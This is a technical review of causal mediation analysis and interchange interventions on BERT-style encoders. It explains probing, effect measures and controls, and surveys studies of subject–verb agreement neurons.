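# Causal mediation and interchange interventions on encoder transformers

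## Encoder transformers and the difference between encoded and used information

Causal mediation analysis and interchange interventions are methods for finding which parts of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. In both, the experimenter runs the network on one input, overwrites part of its internal state with the value that part took on a different input, and records how the output changes. Researchers have applied these methods to encoder transformers, a family of networks that includes BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its relatives RoBERTa and DistilBERT. In these networks, the representation of each token can depend on the tokens on both sides of it.

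Researchers intervene on a network because it can store a fact about a sentence and never use it. Finding the fact inside the network therefore does not by itself explain anything the network does. Knowing what BERT computes, and where, helps explain how this can happen.

### One vector per token per layer

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) puts a special token called [CLS] in front of every input and uses another special token to separate sentences when there are two. Each token's starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for which sentence it belongs to.

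In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original models, that vector has 768 numbers, and 12 layers revise it in turn. (BERT-large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers.) For BERT-base, a ten-token sentence produces a grid of 130 vectors, ten for the input and ten for each layer, or just under 100,000 numbers. Researchers often call each of these numbers a neuron.

Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, 12 of them in BERT-base. For token $i$, a head computes a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ for every token $j$ in the text, by comparing one projection of $i$'s vector with another projection of $j$'s. The weights sum to one. The head's output for token $i$ is then a weighted sum over all the tokens:

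$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(x_j W_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is token $j$'s vector, and $W_V$, $b_V$ and $W_O$ are learned weights. The second part of the layer, the feed-forward network, expands each token's vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 768. It works on one token at a time, so it cannot move information between tokens. The plural ending of a subject noun can therefore influence the computation at the verb's position only through attention.

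Neither part overwrites the token's vector. Each adds something to it. *A Practical Review* puts this in one line, where $a$ is the output of the attention heads and $f$ that of the feed-forward network (*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) is the full title):

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless something removes it. They were writing about decoder models such as GPT-3 and set aside layer normalization, which rescales each vector. BERT normalizes after every addition, so its residual stream is only roughly a sum.

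*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) splits the output of BERT's attention block into a part that comes from the token's own vector and a part that comes from the rest of the text, and compares their lengths. Based on attention weights alone, the share from context would be 97% in BERT-base. The average falls to about 19% when the calculation includes the residual connection and normalization. The share is relatively large in the middle and later layers at [MASK] tokens, where the model has to work out a missing word from its surroundings. These lengths don't show how much each part affects the model's prediction, because even a short vector may change a singular verb to a plural one if it points in the right direction.

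Because attention in BERT is two-sided, changing one word can change every token's vector after a single layer, which matters for every experiment on encoders. In a decoder, a token can't attend to later tokens, so changing the fifth word leaves the vectors of the first four unchanged.

### Two kinds of output

BERT is trained to predict missing words. Devlin and colleagues chose 15% of the tokens in each training text for prediction and replaced most of those with a [MASK] token. An output layer uses the final vector at each chosen position to assign a probability to every word in the vocabulary. For "The keys to the cabinet [MASK] on the table", a researcher can compare the probabilities BERT assigns to "are" and "is".

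The other kind of output is a class. In natural language inference, the input is a pair of sentences, and the class indicates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The final vector at [CLS], which Devlin and colleagues write as $C$, goes into a small classifier that computes $\text{softmax}(CW^{\top})$, where $W$ has one row per class. Training on labelled examples, known as fine-tuning, sets $W$ and adjusts all of BERT's other weights.

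In this arrangement, the classifier receives only the [CLS] vector from the last layer. The other tokens' last-layer vectors cannot affect the predicted class, so any information they encode is unused.

### What a probe can and cannot show

The usual way to look for information inside a network is to train a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method formally. A model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output $y$, and $f_l(x)$ is what it computes at layer $l$. The probe is a separate model $g$ that learns to predict some property $z$, such as part of speech or tense, from $f_l(x)$. If $g$ does well on new examples, the researcher concludes that layer $l$ encodes $z$. Neither the training nor the scoring of the probe involves what $f$ does after layer $l$, including its output $y$.

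The probe may also have learned the task by itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trained the probe on those labels. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorizing words. They define the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

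The experiments used an older recurrent model called ELMo. A linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer had almost the same tagging accuracy, 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of only 4.5.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is a poor imitation of language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible solver only memorizes. The paper proposes a different baseline, but according to Belinkov, later work found the two criteria almost equivalent in practice. Control tasks are still used, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to check that its probes detect more than a state's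 position in a chain of reasoning.

A selective probe is better evidence that a model encodes some information, but it is no evidence that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tried to separate encoding from use experimentally. They filtered a large natural language inference dataset to keep only the pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense cannot help a model trained on this data, because it never varies. They then probed the trained models for tense, using sentences in which it does vary, and compared them with models trained on an equally large sample of the unfiltered data.

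The probes recovered tense with 78% to 83% accuracy from the models whose task had never required it, and with 80% to 83% accuracy from the others. Chance was 50%. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. When the starting vectors were random, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, but the two groups of models still scored about the same. In an artificial version of the task, a probe could even detect a letter that the researchers had scattered at random through the training strings.

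These were recurrent models and a simpler one that adds up word vectors, not transformers. The experiment shows that the training task did not require tense, but not that the trained model's answers don't depend on it, because nobody changed the tense information inside the model and watched the output. Belinkov also cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which models' predictions did tend to follow the properties that were easier to extract. A probe's success may well make it more likely that a model uses a property, but it cannot establish that the model does.

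### A network that computes a sum and ignores it

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the point with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes three whole numbers $(i, j, k)$ and returns their sum. It has three hidden units. The first gives $i$ and $j$ a weight of 1 and $k$ a weight of 0, so it holds $i+j$. The second gives all three numbers a weight of 1, so it holds $i+j+k$. The third ignores $i$ and $j$ and holds $k$. The output is the sum of the three units, weighted by 0, 1 and 0.

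The network gets its answer from its second unit, which adds all three numbers in one step. Its first unit equals $i+j$ and its third equals $k$, but both have an output weight of zero. If a researcher guessed that the network adds the way a person might, first $i+j$ and then $k$, probes would seem to confirm the guess by recovering both values perfectly. No control task could cast doubt on the probes' results, because each probe only has to copy a unit's value.

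Swapping exposes this at once. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), and replace one hidden unit at a time with the value it takes on (4, 5, 6):

| Hidden unit | Holds | Value on (1, 2, 3) | Value on (4, 5, 6) | Output weight | Output on (1, 2, 3) after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $i+j$ | 3 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | $i+j+k$ | 6 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| 3 | $k$ | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

If the first unit supplied the partial sum, putting 9 there would have changed the output to 9 + 3 = 12, but the output stayed at 6.

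The weights in this example were chosen to produce this result, so it shows only that a probe can perfectly decode information that has no causal effect. A milder mismatch occurs in trained models. Geiger and colleagues probed a fine-tuned BERT for a logical relation between two noun phrases. The probes found the relation at nearly every site they examined, even when scored by selectivity, but interchange interventions showed that it had a causal effect at only a few.

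### Minimal pairs and the network as a causal graph

A swap needs two inputs, and the interpretation of the result depends on which inputs are chosen. Ideally they form a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in only one property. "The key to the cabinet [MASK] rusty" and "The keys to the cabinet [MASK] rusty" differ only in the number of the subject. If copying an activation from the second sentence into the first makes "are" more likely, that activation carried information about number that the model used. When the sentences differ in other ways too, it is less clear which difference caused the effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) compares "The nurse said that" with "The man said that" to study gender bias. The second prompt specifies the gender but also removes the occupation.

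It also helps if both sentences have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

Treating the network as a causal graph justifies the word "used". Each activation is a variable whose value the network computes from earlier activations. The input is an ancestor of everything else in the graph, including the output. An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged, and the network then recomputes everything downstream.

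In most sciences, it is hard to learn what would have happened to the same subject under a different treatment. A doctor who gives a patient drug A cannot observe what drug B would have done for that patient at the same moment. In 1986, the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Clinical trials get around it by giving the drugs to different groups and comparing averages, which gives the average effect for the population but not the effect on each individual.

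Vig and colleagues point out that a trained network does not have this problem. Its weights stay fixed between runs, and the same sentence always produces the same activations if the random elements of training are switched off. The experimenter can run a sentence untouched, run it again with one neuron altered, and attribute the whole difference to that neuron. The effect is exact for that sentence, but the experimenter has to test a sample of other sentences to estimate whether it holds more generally.

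Full access does not make the network easy to understand. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab observe that anyone can already trace a model's arithmetic step by step, but that doing so answers none of the questions people usually have about the model. Somebody still has to propose what a given site represents, and the researchers call the number of possible proposals "astronomical". They use probes to narrow the search. Given the evidence above, it seems sensible to use probes to decide where to look and interventions to test the resulting proposals.

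### Where the methods came from

Mediation analysis comes from statistics, where James Robins and Sander Greenland (1992) and Judea Pearl (2001) worked out how to divide an effect into the part that runs through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, and patients treat them with aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

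Researchers began intervening on the internal states of language models before transformers became dominant. In 2018 Mario Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes on a recurrent model, which processes a sentence word by word, and then used the probes' gradients to adjust the model's hidden states as it ran. They measured how this affected subject–verb agreement. However, the adjusted states came from using the probes, not from running the model on any real sentence.

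Two papers from 2020 brought these methods to transformers. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators and measured how much of the effect of editing a prompt passes through them. They worked mainly on GPT-2, a decoder, but ran some of their analyses on three masked language models. Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts introduced the interchange intervention in a study of how natural language inference models handle negation and word meaning. They wanted to know whether a site inside the network plays the same part as a named variable in a small algorithm. Both groups performed nearly the same operation on the network, taking an activation from one run and putting it into another.

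## How a swap is carried out and how its effect is measured

Every swap experiment follows the same steps, whichever part of the network the experimenter changes. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, test BERT on sentences such as "The doctor near the cars [MASK] it". The missing verb should be singular ("observes"), although the nearest noun is plural. A swap on this sentence goes like this:

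1. Choose a base input, a source input and a site. The base is the sentence above, and the source is "The doctors near the cars [MASK] it". The site could be one neuron in the vector for "doctor" after layer 5.
2. Run the network on the source and store the activation at the site.
3. Run the network on the base, and overwrite the activation at the site with the stored one.
4. Let all later layers compute as usual from the altered state.
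5. Read the output and compare it with the output of an untouched run on the base.

The experimenter then repeats this for other sites and other pairs of sentences. Mueller and colleagues count 9,984 neurons in BERT-base (768 for the input and 768 for each of the 12 layers) and use up to 200 sentences per grammatical construction. Swapping each neuron on its own in 200 sentences would take almost two million altered runs for one construction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend starting with large sites, such as whole token vectors, then moving to smaller ones.

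The later layers recompute their outputs after the swap, so the measured effect includes every path by which the changed activation can reach the output. A variant called path patching lets the change reach only one chosen later component.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The output measure in the agreement studies is a ratio of two probabilities. For a singular base sentence $u$, Mueller and colleagues put the wrong verb form on top:

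$$y(u) = \frac{p(\text{observe} \mid u)}{p(\text{observes} \mid u)}$$

If $y$ is below 1, the model assigns a higher probability to the correct form. Changing "doctor" to "doctors" gives a plural sentence $u'$, for which "observe" is correct, so the same ratio should be above 1.

Let $z$ be the mediator, for instance one neuron, and let $z(u)$ be the value it takes when the network reads $u$. Write $y(u, z(u'))$ for the ratio when the network reads $u$ but the mediator has the value it would take on $u'$. In this notation, the three effects that Vig and colleagues define are:

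$$\text{Total effect} = \frac{y(u')}{y(u)} - 1$$

$$\text{Natural direct effect} = \frac{y(u', z(u))}{y(u)} - 1$$

$$\text{Natural indirect effect} = \frac{y(u, z(u'))}{y(u)} - 1$$

Subtracting 1 means that an effect of zero stands for no change. The experimenter averages each effect over many sentences.

The natural indirect effect comes from the swap described above, in which the sentence stays the same and only the mediator changes. For the natural direct effect, the sentence changes and the mediator keeps its old value. That is also a swap, with the plural sentence as the base and the singular one as the source. Here is an example with invented numbers:

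| Sentence the network reads | Neuron's value comes from | $y$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The doctor …" | "The doctor …" | 0.05 | |
| "The doctors …" | "The doctors …" | 20 | Total: 20/0.05 − 1 = 399 |
| "The doctor …" | "The doctors …" | 0.10 | Indirect: 0.10/0.05 − 1 = 1 |
| "The doctors …" | "The doctor …" | 15 | Direct: 15/0.05 − 1 = 299 |

One might expect the direct and indirect effects to add up to the total, but 299 + 1 is 300, not 399. They add up only if changing the neuron shifts $y$ by the same amount in both sentences:

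$$y(u') - y(u', z(u)) = y(u, z(u')) - y(u)$$

This is the no-interaction condition. In the example, the left side is 20 − 15 = 5 and the right side is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. Their difference, 4.95, divided by the base ratio of 0.05 gives the missing 99.

A nonlinear network may not meet this condition. Vig and colleagues checked it for GPT-2's attention heads on a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, comparing the two sides for every head and sentence. A line fitted through the points had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78% of the variance, so the condition held approximately.

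### When the interaction is large

The size of the interaction depends partly on how different the two sentences are. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on the interaction with three factors: how far the edit moves the mediator, how far it moves everything that bypasses the mediator, and how strongly the output measure curves between the four runs in the table. A small edit keeps the first two factors small. If the rest of the network is linear over the range those runs span, the interaction is zero however large the edit is.

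They also measured the practical consequences in GPT-2 small by ranking its attention heads twice, once for each direction of the swap. For subject–verb agreement, where the edit changes one word from singular to plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. For gender bias prompts it was 0.603. In a third task, indirect object identification, the model reads that Mary and John went out together and that John then handed something to somebody, and it has to supply the name "Mary". When the researchers replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Besides making results easier to interpret, minimal pairs therefore make the choice of base sentence matter less. The models in this test were all decoders, but the proof concerns components that write to a residual stream, so this very likely holds for BERT too.

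Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show why the direction of a swap matters. They call restoring correct information in a corrupted run "denoising" and spoiling it in a correct run "noising". Suppose the output is right only if components A and B both carry correct information. If both are wrong, denoising A alone does nothing because B is still wrong, but noising either one breaks a correct output. If either component is enough on its own, denoising either one restores the output, and noising only one has no effect. Neither sentence in the doctor example is corrupted, but an experimenter who swaps in only one direction can still miss a component for the same reason.

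Papers name these quantities differently. Vig and colleagues follow Pearl and measure the natural indirect effect with the original input left in place. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call that quantity the "pure indirect effect" and use "natural indirect effect" for the swap in the other direction. The two effects can differ greatly. For one GPT-2 head that copies names to the output, the pure effect is 2.575 and the natural effect, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues define it, is 0.294.

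Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, similarly used four runs to test whether the effect of one head changes when an earlier head changes. In the same name-completion task, the effect of a name-copying head changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median test, although it changed more for individual replacement values. This result is compatible with the large interaction above because Kadu and colleagues altered a single earlier head, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues altered the whole prompt. It suggests that an effect measured at one site can stay nearly the same after a limited change elsewhere.

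### What makes an effect "natural"

"Natural" refers to the value that the experimenter inserts. Mueller and colleagues explain that the neuron takes this value on another real input, whereas it might never take a fixed value such as zero on real text. (Replacing activations with zeros or averages is a kind of removal test, and a later section compares these with swaps.)

Some evidence suggests that real inputs give more trustworthy results than noisy ones. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of producing the second input for a swap: replacing a key word with a similar word, or adding random noise to the word's embedding. In the name-completion task, GPT-2's name-copying heads normally give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda exchanged the names, the heads behaved the same way with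 the names' roles reversed. With noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

This also changed how important the heads appeared in the swaps. Restoring one group of earlier heads recovered all of the model's preference for the right name after word replacement (a score of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only about half after noise (0.49).

Although the inserted value is natural, the resulting internal state may not be. After a one-neuron swap, the vector for "doctor" has 767 numbers from the singular sentence and one from the plural sentence, and no sentence may produce that combination. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an inserted value may be incompatible with its new context. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measured three other kinds of intervention, including one that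 swaps subspaces, and found that all three produced internal states that differed from natural ones by more than natural states differ from each other.

### Choosing a measure

A swap can also be scored with measures other than the ratio $y$, and these can make the same result look very different. The most common alternative is the logit difference. Logits are the scores that the output layer computes before converting them to probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. For the doctor sentence, the logit difference between "observe" and "observes" is therefore $\log y$.

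Researchers often express a result as normalised recovery, which compares the effect of the swap with the effect of changing the whole input:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{swap}} - m_{\text{base}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $m$ is the measure the researcher has chosen. A recovery of 0 means the swap had no effect on $m$, and a recovery of 1 means it had the same effect as changing the input. Zhang and Nanda apply the formula to logit differences, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, also uses it. The formula is unreliable when $m$ is nearly the same for both inputs, because the denominator is then close to zero.

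For the invented example, the share of the full change that the single neuron accounts for depends almost entirely on the measure:

| Measure | Base | One neuron swapped | Sentence changed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio $y$ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.25% |
| Probability of "observe" if only the two forms count | 0.048 | 0.091 | 0.952 | 4.8% |
| Logit difference $\log y$ | −3.00 | −2.30 | 3.00 | 12% |
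| Preferred verb form | observes | observes | observe | 0% |

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Each component adds to the residual stream, and the logits are a nearly linear function of the final residual stream, so a component can easily shift a logit difference by a fixed amount. But adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The argument is somewhat weaker for BERT because of its repeated normalization, but it probably still holds.

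The scale also determines whether two parts of a network seem to interact. The neuron in the example shifts the ratio $y$ by 5 in the plural sentence and by 0.05 in the singular one, so its effect on $y$ is a hundred times larger in the plural sentence. Its effect on $\log y$, however, is smaller in the plural sentence (0.29) than in the singular one (0.69).

Measuring effects as ratios can also make the effect of swapping many neurons together exceed the sum of their separate effects. If swapping each of ten neurons doubles $y$, each has an indirect effect of 1, so their separate effects sum to 10. But swapping all ten multiplies $y$ by 1,024, an effect of 1,023. On the logit scale, the ten contributions add up. Vig and colleagues found that the separate effects of GPT-2 small's neurons on gender bias summed to 4.0, while swapping all of them had an effect of 112.3, and they concluded that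 neurons combine synergistically. At least part of that gap could come from measuring a ratio.

Plain probabilities can also hide components that make the model worse. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. In their altered prompts, the average probability of the right name was only 0.03, so no swap could lower it by more than 0.03. One head known to push GPT-2 towards the wrong name scored −0.022 and missed the cut-off of −0.027. They did detect this head when they used the logit difference, which has no such floor.

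Logit differences can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a swap which merely damages the model tends to even out its predictions, which looks like progress if the model started with a strong preference for the other answer. In the doctor example, a swap that scrambled the vector and left the two verb forms equally likely would move $\log y$ from −3 to 0, a recovery of 50%. Checking the probability of each form separately helps to catch this.

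The simplest measure for a classifier is how often a swap changes the predicted label, which *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) calls the output change rate. The paper also reports the share of initially correct answers that become wrong and the share of initially wrong answers that become correct. Counting label changes misses any effect too small to cross a decision boundary and attributes the whole change to whichever component pushes the output across it, so it is a poor way to search for small contributions. It suits experiments in which a hypothesis predicts a specific label for every swap, as interchange intervention accuracy requires.

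### When a few sentences dominate the average

A single sentence can dominate an average of ratios. Suppose a swap doubles $y$ in nine sentences, an effect of 1 each, and raises it from 0.0001 to 0.1 in a tenth, an effect of 999. The average effect is about 101. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios and converting back gives a typical increase by a factor of 3.7, and the median increase is by a factor of 2.

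The ratio scale is also asymmetric, because a swap's effect has no upper limit but cannot fall below −1. If swapping a neuron doubles $y$ in one sentence and halves it in another, the effects are 1 and −0.5, which average to 0.25 even though the two changes cancel out on the logit scale. A small positive average is therefore weak evidence that a neuron favours one verb form.

Total effects in real models are large enough for this to matter. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, show that the total effect for agreement equals

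$$\frac{1}{y(u_{\text{sg}})\, y(u_{\text{pl}})} - 1$$

where each $y$ has the wrong form for its own sentence on top. A model that finds the right form 50 times as likely as the wrong one in both sentences has a total effect of 2,499. For GPT-2 they report average total effects between 1,000 and 5,000 when the subject and verb are adjacent, and a handful of very confident predictions could account for much of such an average.

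Vig and colleagues divide by the base ratio because $y$ varies so much between examples, but the resulting effects are still uneven. In GPT-2 small, the average total effect was 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones, so the overall figure of 112 describes neither group well. They repeated their analyses with three other measures, including a simple difference between normalised probabilities, and found broadly the same patterns. This agreement supports their findings about which components matter, but not about how large the effects are.

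Resampling shows how much a result depends on a few examples. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) draws 1,000 new samples from its matched input pairs and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. It resamples whole pairs because two runs on the same pair are not independent. These intervals don't account for how the attention heads were chosen. Picking the neurons with the largest effects and then reporting those effects on the same sentences tends to overstate them, so experimenters should measure them again on new sentences.

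### What is different in an encoder

Most recent advice on swaps, including all of Zhang and Nanda's, comes from experiments on decoders. Encoders differ mainly in how far a single edit spreads.

BERT's attention is bidirectional, so changing the subject can alter the vector at every other position. If an experimenter swaps only the vector at "doctor" after layer 6, the other positions still contain information about the singular subject. A weak effect doesn't show that BERT ignored the subject's number, because that information may already have moved to [MASK]. Swapping several positions together can show whether it did.

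Some results follow from the architecture alone. They hold for any pair of sentences that differ in a single token, whatever BERT has learned:

| Whole vectors swapped | Result |
|---|---|
| Embedding layer, at the changed word | Same output as the source sentence |
| Embedding layer, at any other word | No change |
| Any one layer, at all positions | Same output as the source sentence |
| Last layer, at the position that is read out | Same output as the source sentence |
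| Last layer, at any other position | No change |

Swapping the whole embedding of "doctor" for that of "doctors" is the same as changing the word, so it produces the total effect. In the last layer, only the vector at [MASK], or at [CLS] in a classifier, can affect the output. A map of effects by layer and position must therefore begin at the subject and end at the position read out. Only swaps in the layers in between can show when the information moves and which positions it passes through.

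The two inputs also have to align token by token. If the tokenizer split "doctors" into two pieces, every later word would move one place to the right, and the swap would copy one word's vector into another word's position. Mueller and colleagues restricted their subjects and verbs to single tokens for this reason, and because it is unclear how to compare the probabilities of words with different numbers of tokens in a masked language model. (The section on attention discusses how to score longer continuations.) They left out XLM-R, a newer multilingual encoder, because its tokenizer split too many of their words. The restriction favours short, common words, so the results may not hold for rarer ones.

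### Controls

The simplest control uses the same sentence as both base and source, so the output should not change apart from rounding error. Rounding error matters when effects are tiny. Kadu and colleagues reran their experiment with the inputs in reverse order and in different batch sizes, and used the resulting differences as a noise floor. Of the 268 usable measurements on their control heads, only 111 were more than ten times this floor.

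A more informative control uses a different source sentence with the same value of the property under study. For the doctor sentence, the source could be "The lawyer near the cars [MASK] it", which also has a singular subject. If copying a neuron from this sentence raises the probability of "observe" as much as copying it from "The doctors …", the effect is not due to number. It may come from the identity of the noun or from disturbing the vector.

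Mueller and colleagues tested a related worry, that their neurons might track familiar word pairs instead of grammar. They exchanged words between common pairs such as "coaxial cable" and "police officer", and found the 30 neurons in multilingual BERT with the largest effects. These had almost no overlap with the top 30 neurons for agreement. That is roughly what one would expect from unrelated sets, since two random sets of 30 neurons would share at least one member only about 9% of the time.

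Random sites provide a baseline for how much any swap of that size changes the output, but they have to be comparable with the site under study. Kadu and colleagues took their control heads from layers 0 to 3, while the earlier heads in the pairs they studied were in layers 7 and 8. They acknowledge that a difference between the groups could reflect depth. In an encoder, a random neuron should come from the same layer and position as the neuron under study. Zhang and Nanda's rule of two standard deviations can't replace such a baseline, because if the effects of 144 heads followed a bell curve, six or seven would pass by chance.

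Finally, researchers run the same experiment on an untrained network with random weights. Finlayson and colleagues found total effects near zero in such models, and Vig and colleagues measured 0.12 for gender bias in an untrained GPT-2 small, against 112 in the trained one. These results show that the effects come from training, not the architecture. But this test is easy to pass, because an untrained network hardly favours either answer whichever sentence it is given, so no site inside it could have a large effect. Swapping in activations from a source with the same value of the property is a harder test, because it keeps the trained network and changes only the activations swapped in.

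## Swapping neurons and token positions: subject–verb agreement

Subject–verb agreement suits swap experiments because its minimal pairs can differ in a single noun. Finlayson and colleagues developed the design using five sizes of GPT-2; Transformer-XL, a decoder that can draw on more earlier text; and XLNet, which learns to predict words in many orders. Mueller and colleagues then applied it to BERT, multilingual BERT and several related models. Their study is still the main source on agreement neurons in encoders, though its measurements can't fully support some of its conclusions.

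### Six sentence structures and two layer patterns

Finlayson and colleagues used six structures:

| Structure | Example | Between subject and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The athlete confuses | Nothing |
| Within a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like | Nothing (the subject of "like" is "lawyers") |
| Across one adverb | The kids gently admire | One adverb |
| Across two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids | Two adverbs |
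| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | Another noun |
| Across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses | Another noun and its verb |

Finlayson and colleagues generated 300 sentences per structure from templates, rather than taking them from a corpus, to reduce the chance that a model was repeating word combinations from its training text. Adverbs between the subject and verb increased GPT-2's total effect, while prepositional phrases and relative clauses reduced it. The number of words between subject and verb can't explain this difference, since "openly and deliberately" has as many words as "behind the cars". They suggest that an adverb signals an upcoming verb, and they found that adding adverbs raised the probability of both the singular and plural verb forms.

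Finlayson and colleagues then swapped one neuron at a time and averaged the indirect effects of the top 5% of neurons in each layer. In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the effects kept growing towards the last layer when the subject and verb were adjacent. When anything stood between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked at the embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero in the last layer. In XLNet, the effects approached zero in the last layer for every structure. They concluded that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two agreement mechanisms and XLNet has one, perhaps because of its unusual training.

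At least part of this pattern may have a simpler cause. GPT-2 predicts the next word from the last token's vector. When the verb directly follows the subject, the last token is the subject, so the neurons in its last-layer vector directly affect the prediction. When an adverb comes between them, the subject's last-layer vector cannot affect the prediction. If the swaps were made in the subject's vector, as the fall to zero suggests, the two patterns must differ in the top layers, whatever the model has learned. XLNet also fits this explanation, because it predicts a missing word from a separate vector for that word's position, so the subject's last-layer vector cannot affect the prediction even in simple agreement.

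BERT also predicts from a separate position, [MASK]. If adjacent and separated sentences still produce different patterns in BERT, the difference must have another cause.

### BERT and its relatives in five languages

Mueller and colleagues kept three of the six structures: simple agreement, agreement across a prepositional phrase and agreement across a relative clause. They translated the sentences into French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They tested English BERT, multilingual BERT and one encoder for each of the other languages: CamemBERT (French), GermanBERT, BERTje (Dutch) and FinnishBERT. For comparison, they included two decoders, GPT-2 and the multilingual XGLM, each with 24 layers and 25,600 neurons.

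Mueller and colleagues found two layer patterns in every language, one for adjacent subjects and verbs and one for separated ones. This is better evidence of a real difference than the GPT-2 result, because the position of the output is no longer a confound. It still doesn't establish two mechanisms because, as they point out, BERT might encode agreement the same way in both cases and differ only in how it uses that information to predict a word.

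The patterns differed across languages in the monolingual encoders but were similar in multilingual BERT, even for Finnish, which is unrelated to the other four languages. The differences between the monolingual encoders may have little to do with language, because these models also differ in their training text, vocabulary and, in CamemBERT's case, training method.

Training can rearrange an agreement mechanism even when the language stays the same. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed agreement through the training of Pythia, a family of decoders. The largest model they studied, Pythia-1b, chose the right verb form in both sentences of 99.0% of pairs after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, and in both sentences of 94.8% of pairs at the end. Two attention heads controlled agreement early in training, but a third had taken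 over by the end.

### Overlap between sentence structures

Structures with similar patterns across layers can still involve different neurons, so Mueller and colleagues took the 30 neurons with the largest indirect effects for each structure, from any layer, and counted how many appeared on more than one list. In multilingual BERT, the English structures shared many neurons, but in an untrained copy of the model they shared almost none. The amount of overlap varied, so some neurons seem to be specific to one structure.

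Besides the bigram control, they designed two controls based on meaning. Both used nouns with typical adjectives, such as "red apple" and "square T.V.". In one, the model predicted the noun from the adjective before it. In the other, it predicted the adjective after "The apple is". The top neurons for these tasks had little or no overlap with the agreement neurons, so the agreement lists probably don't contain general-purpose neurons that respond to any change of noun.

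A further comparison suggests that the neurons respond to more than grammatical number. Many of the original nouns and verbs split into several tokens, so Mueller and colleagues made a second set of sentences with short, common words such as "cats" and "see". If the top 30 neurons tracked only number, the two sets should have produced nearly identical lists. The lists overlapped significantly but were not nearly identical, and Mueller and colleagues accept that particular words may account for a notable part of the overlap.

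Their statistical baseline of random draws from the whole network is also lenient, because agreement neurons may cluster in a few layers. Two random sets of 30 neurons from a single layer of 768 would share at least one neuron about 70% of the time, compared with 9% for sets drawn from the whole network. An overlap of one or two neurons between structures would therefore mean little, but even clustering in a single layer would not explain a large overlap.

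Two structures can't be expected to share more neurons than one structure shares with itself when its neurons are selected again on new sentences, so it would help to know how stable each list is. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, measured this stability in seven decoders. They split their data in half and, in each half, picked the 1% of neurons whose activations differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Across 67 grammatical phenomena, the two selections shared 63% to 95% of their neurons.

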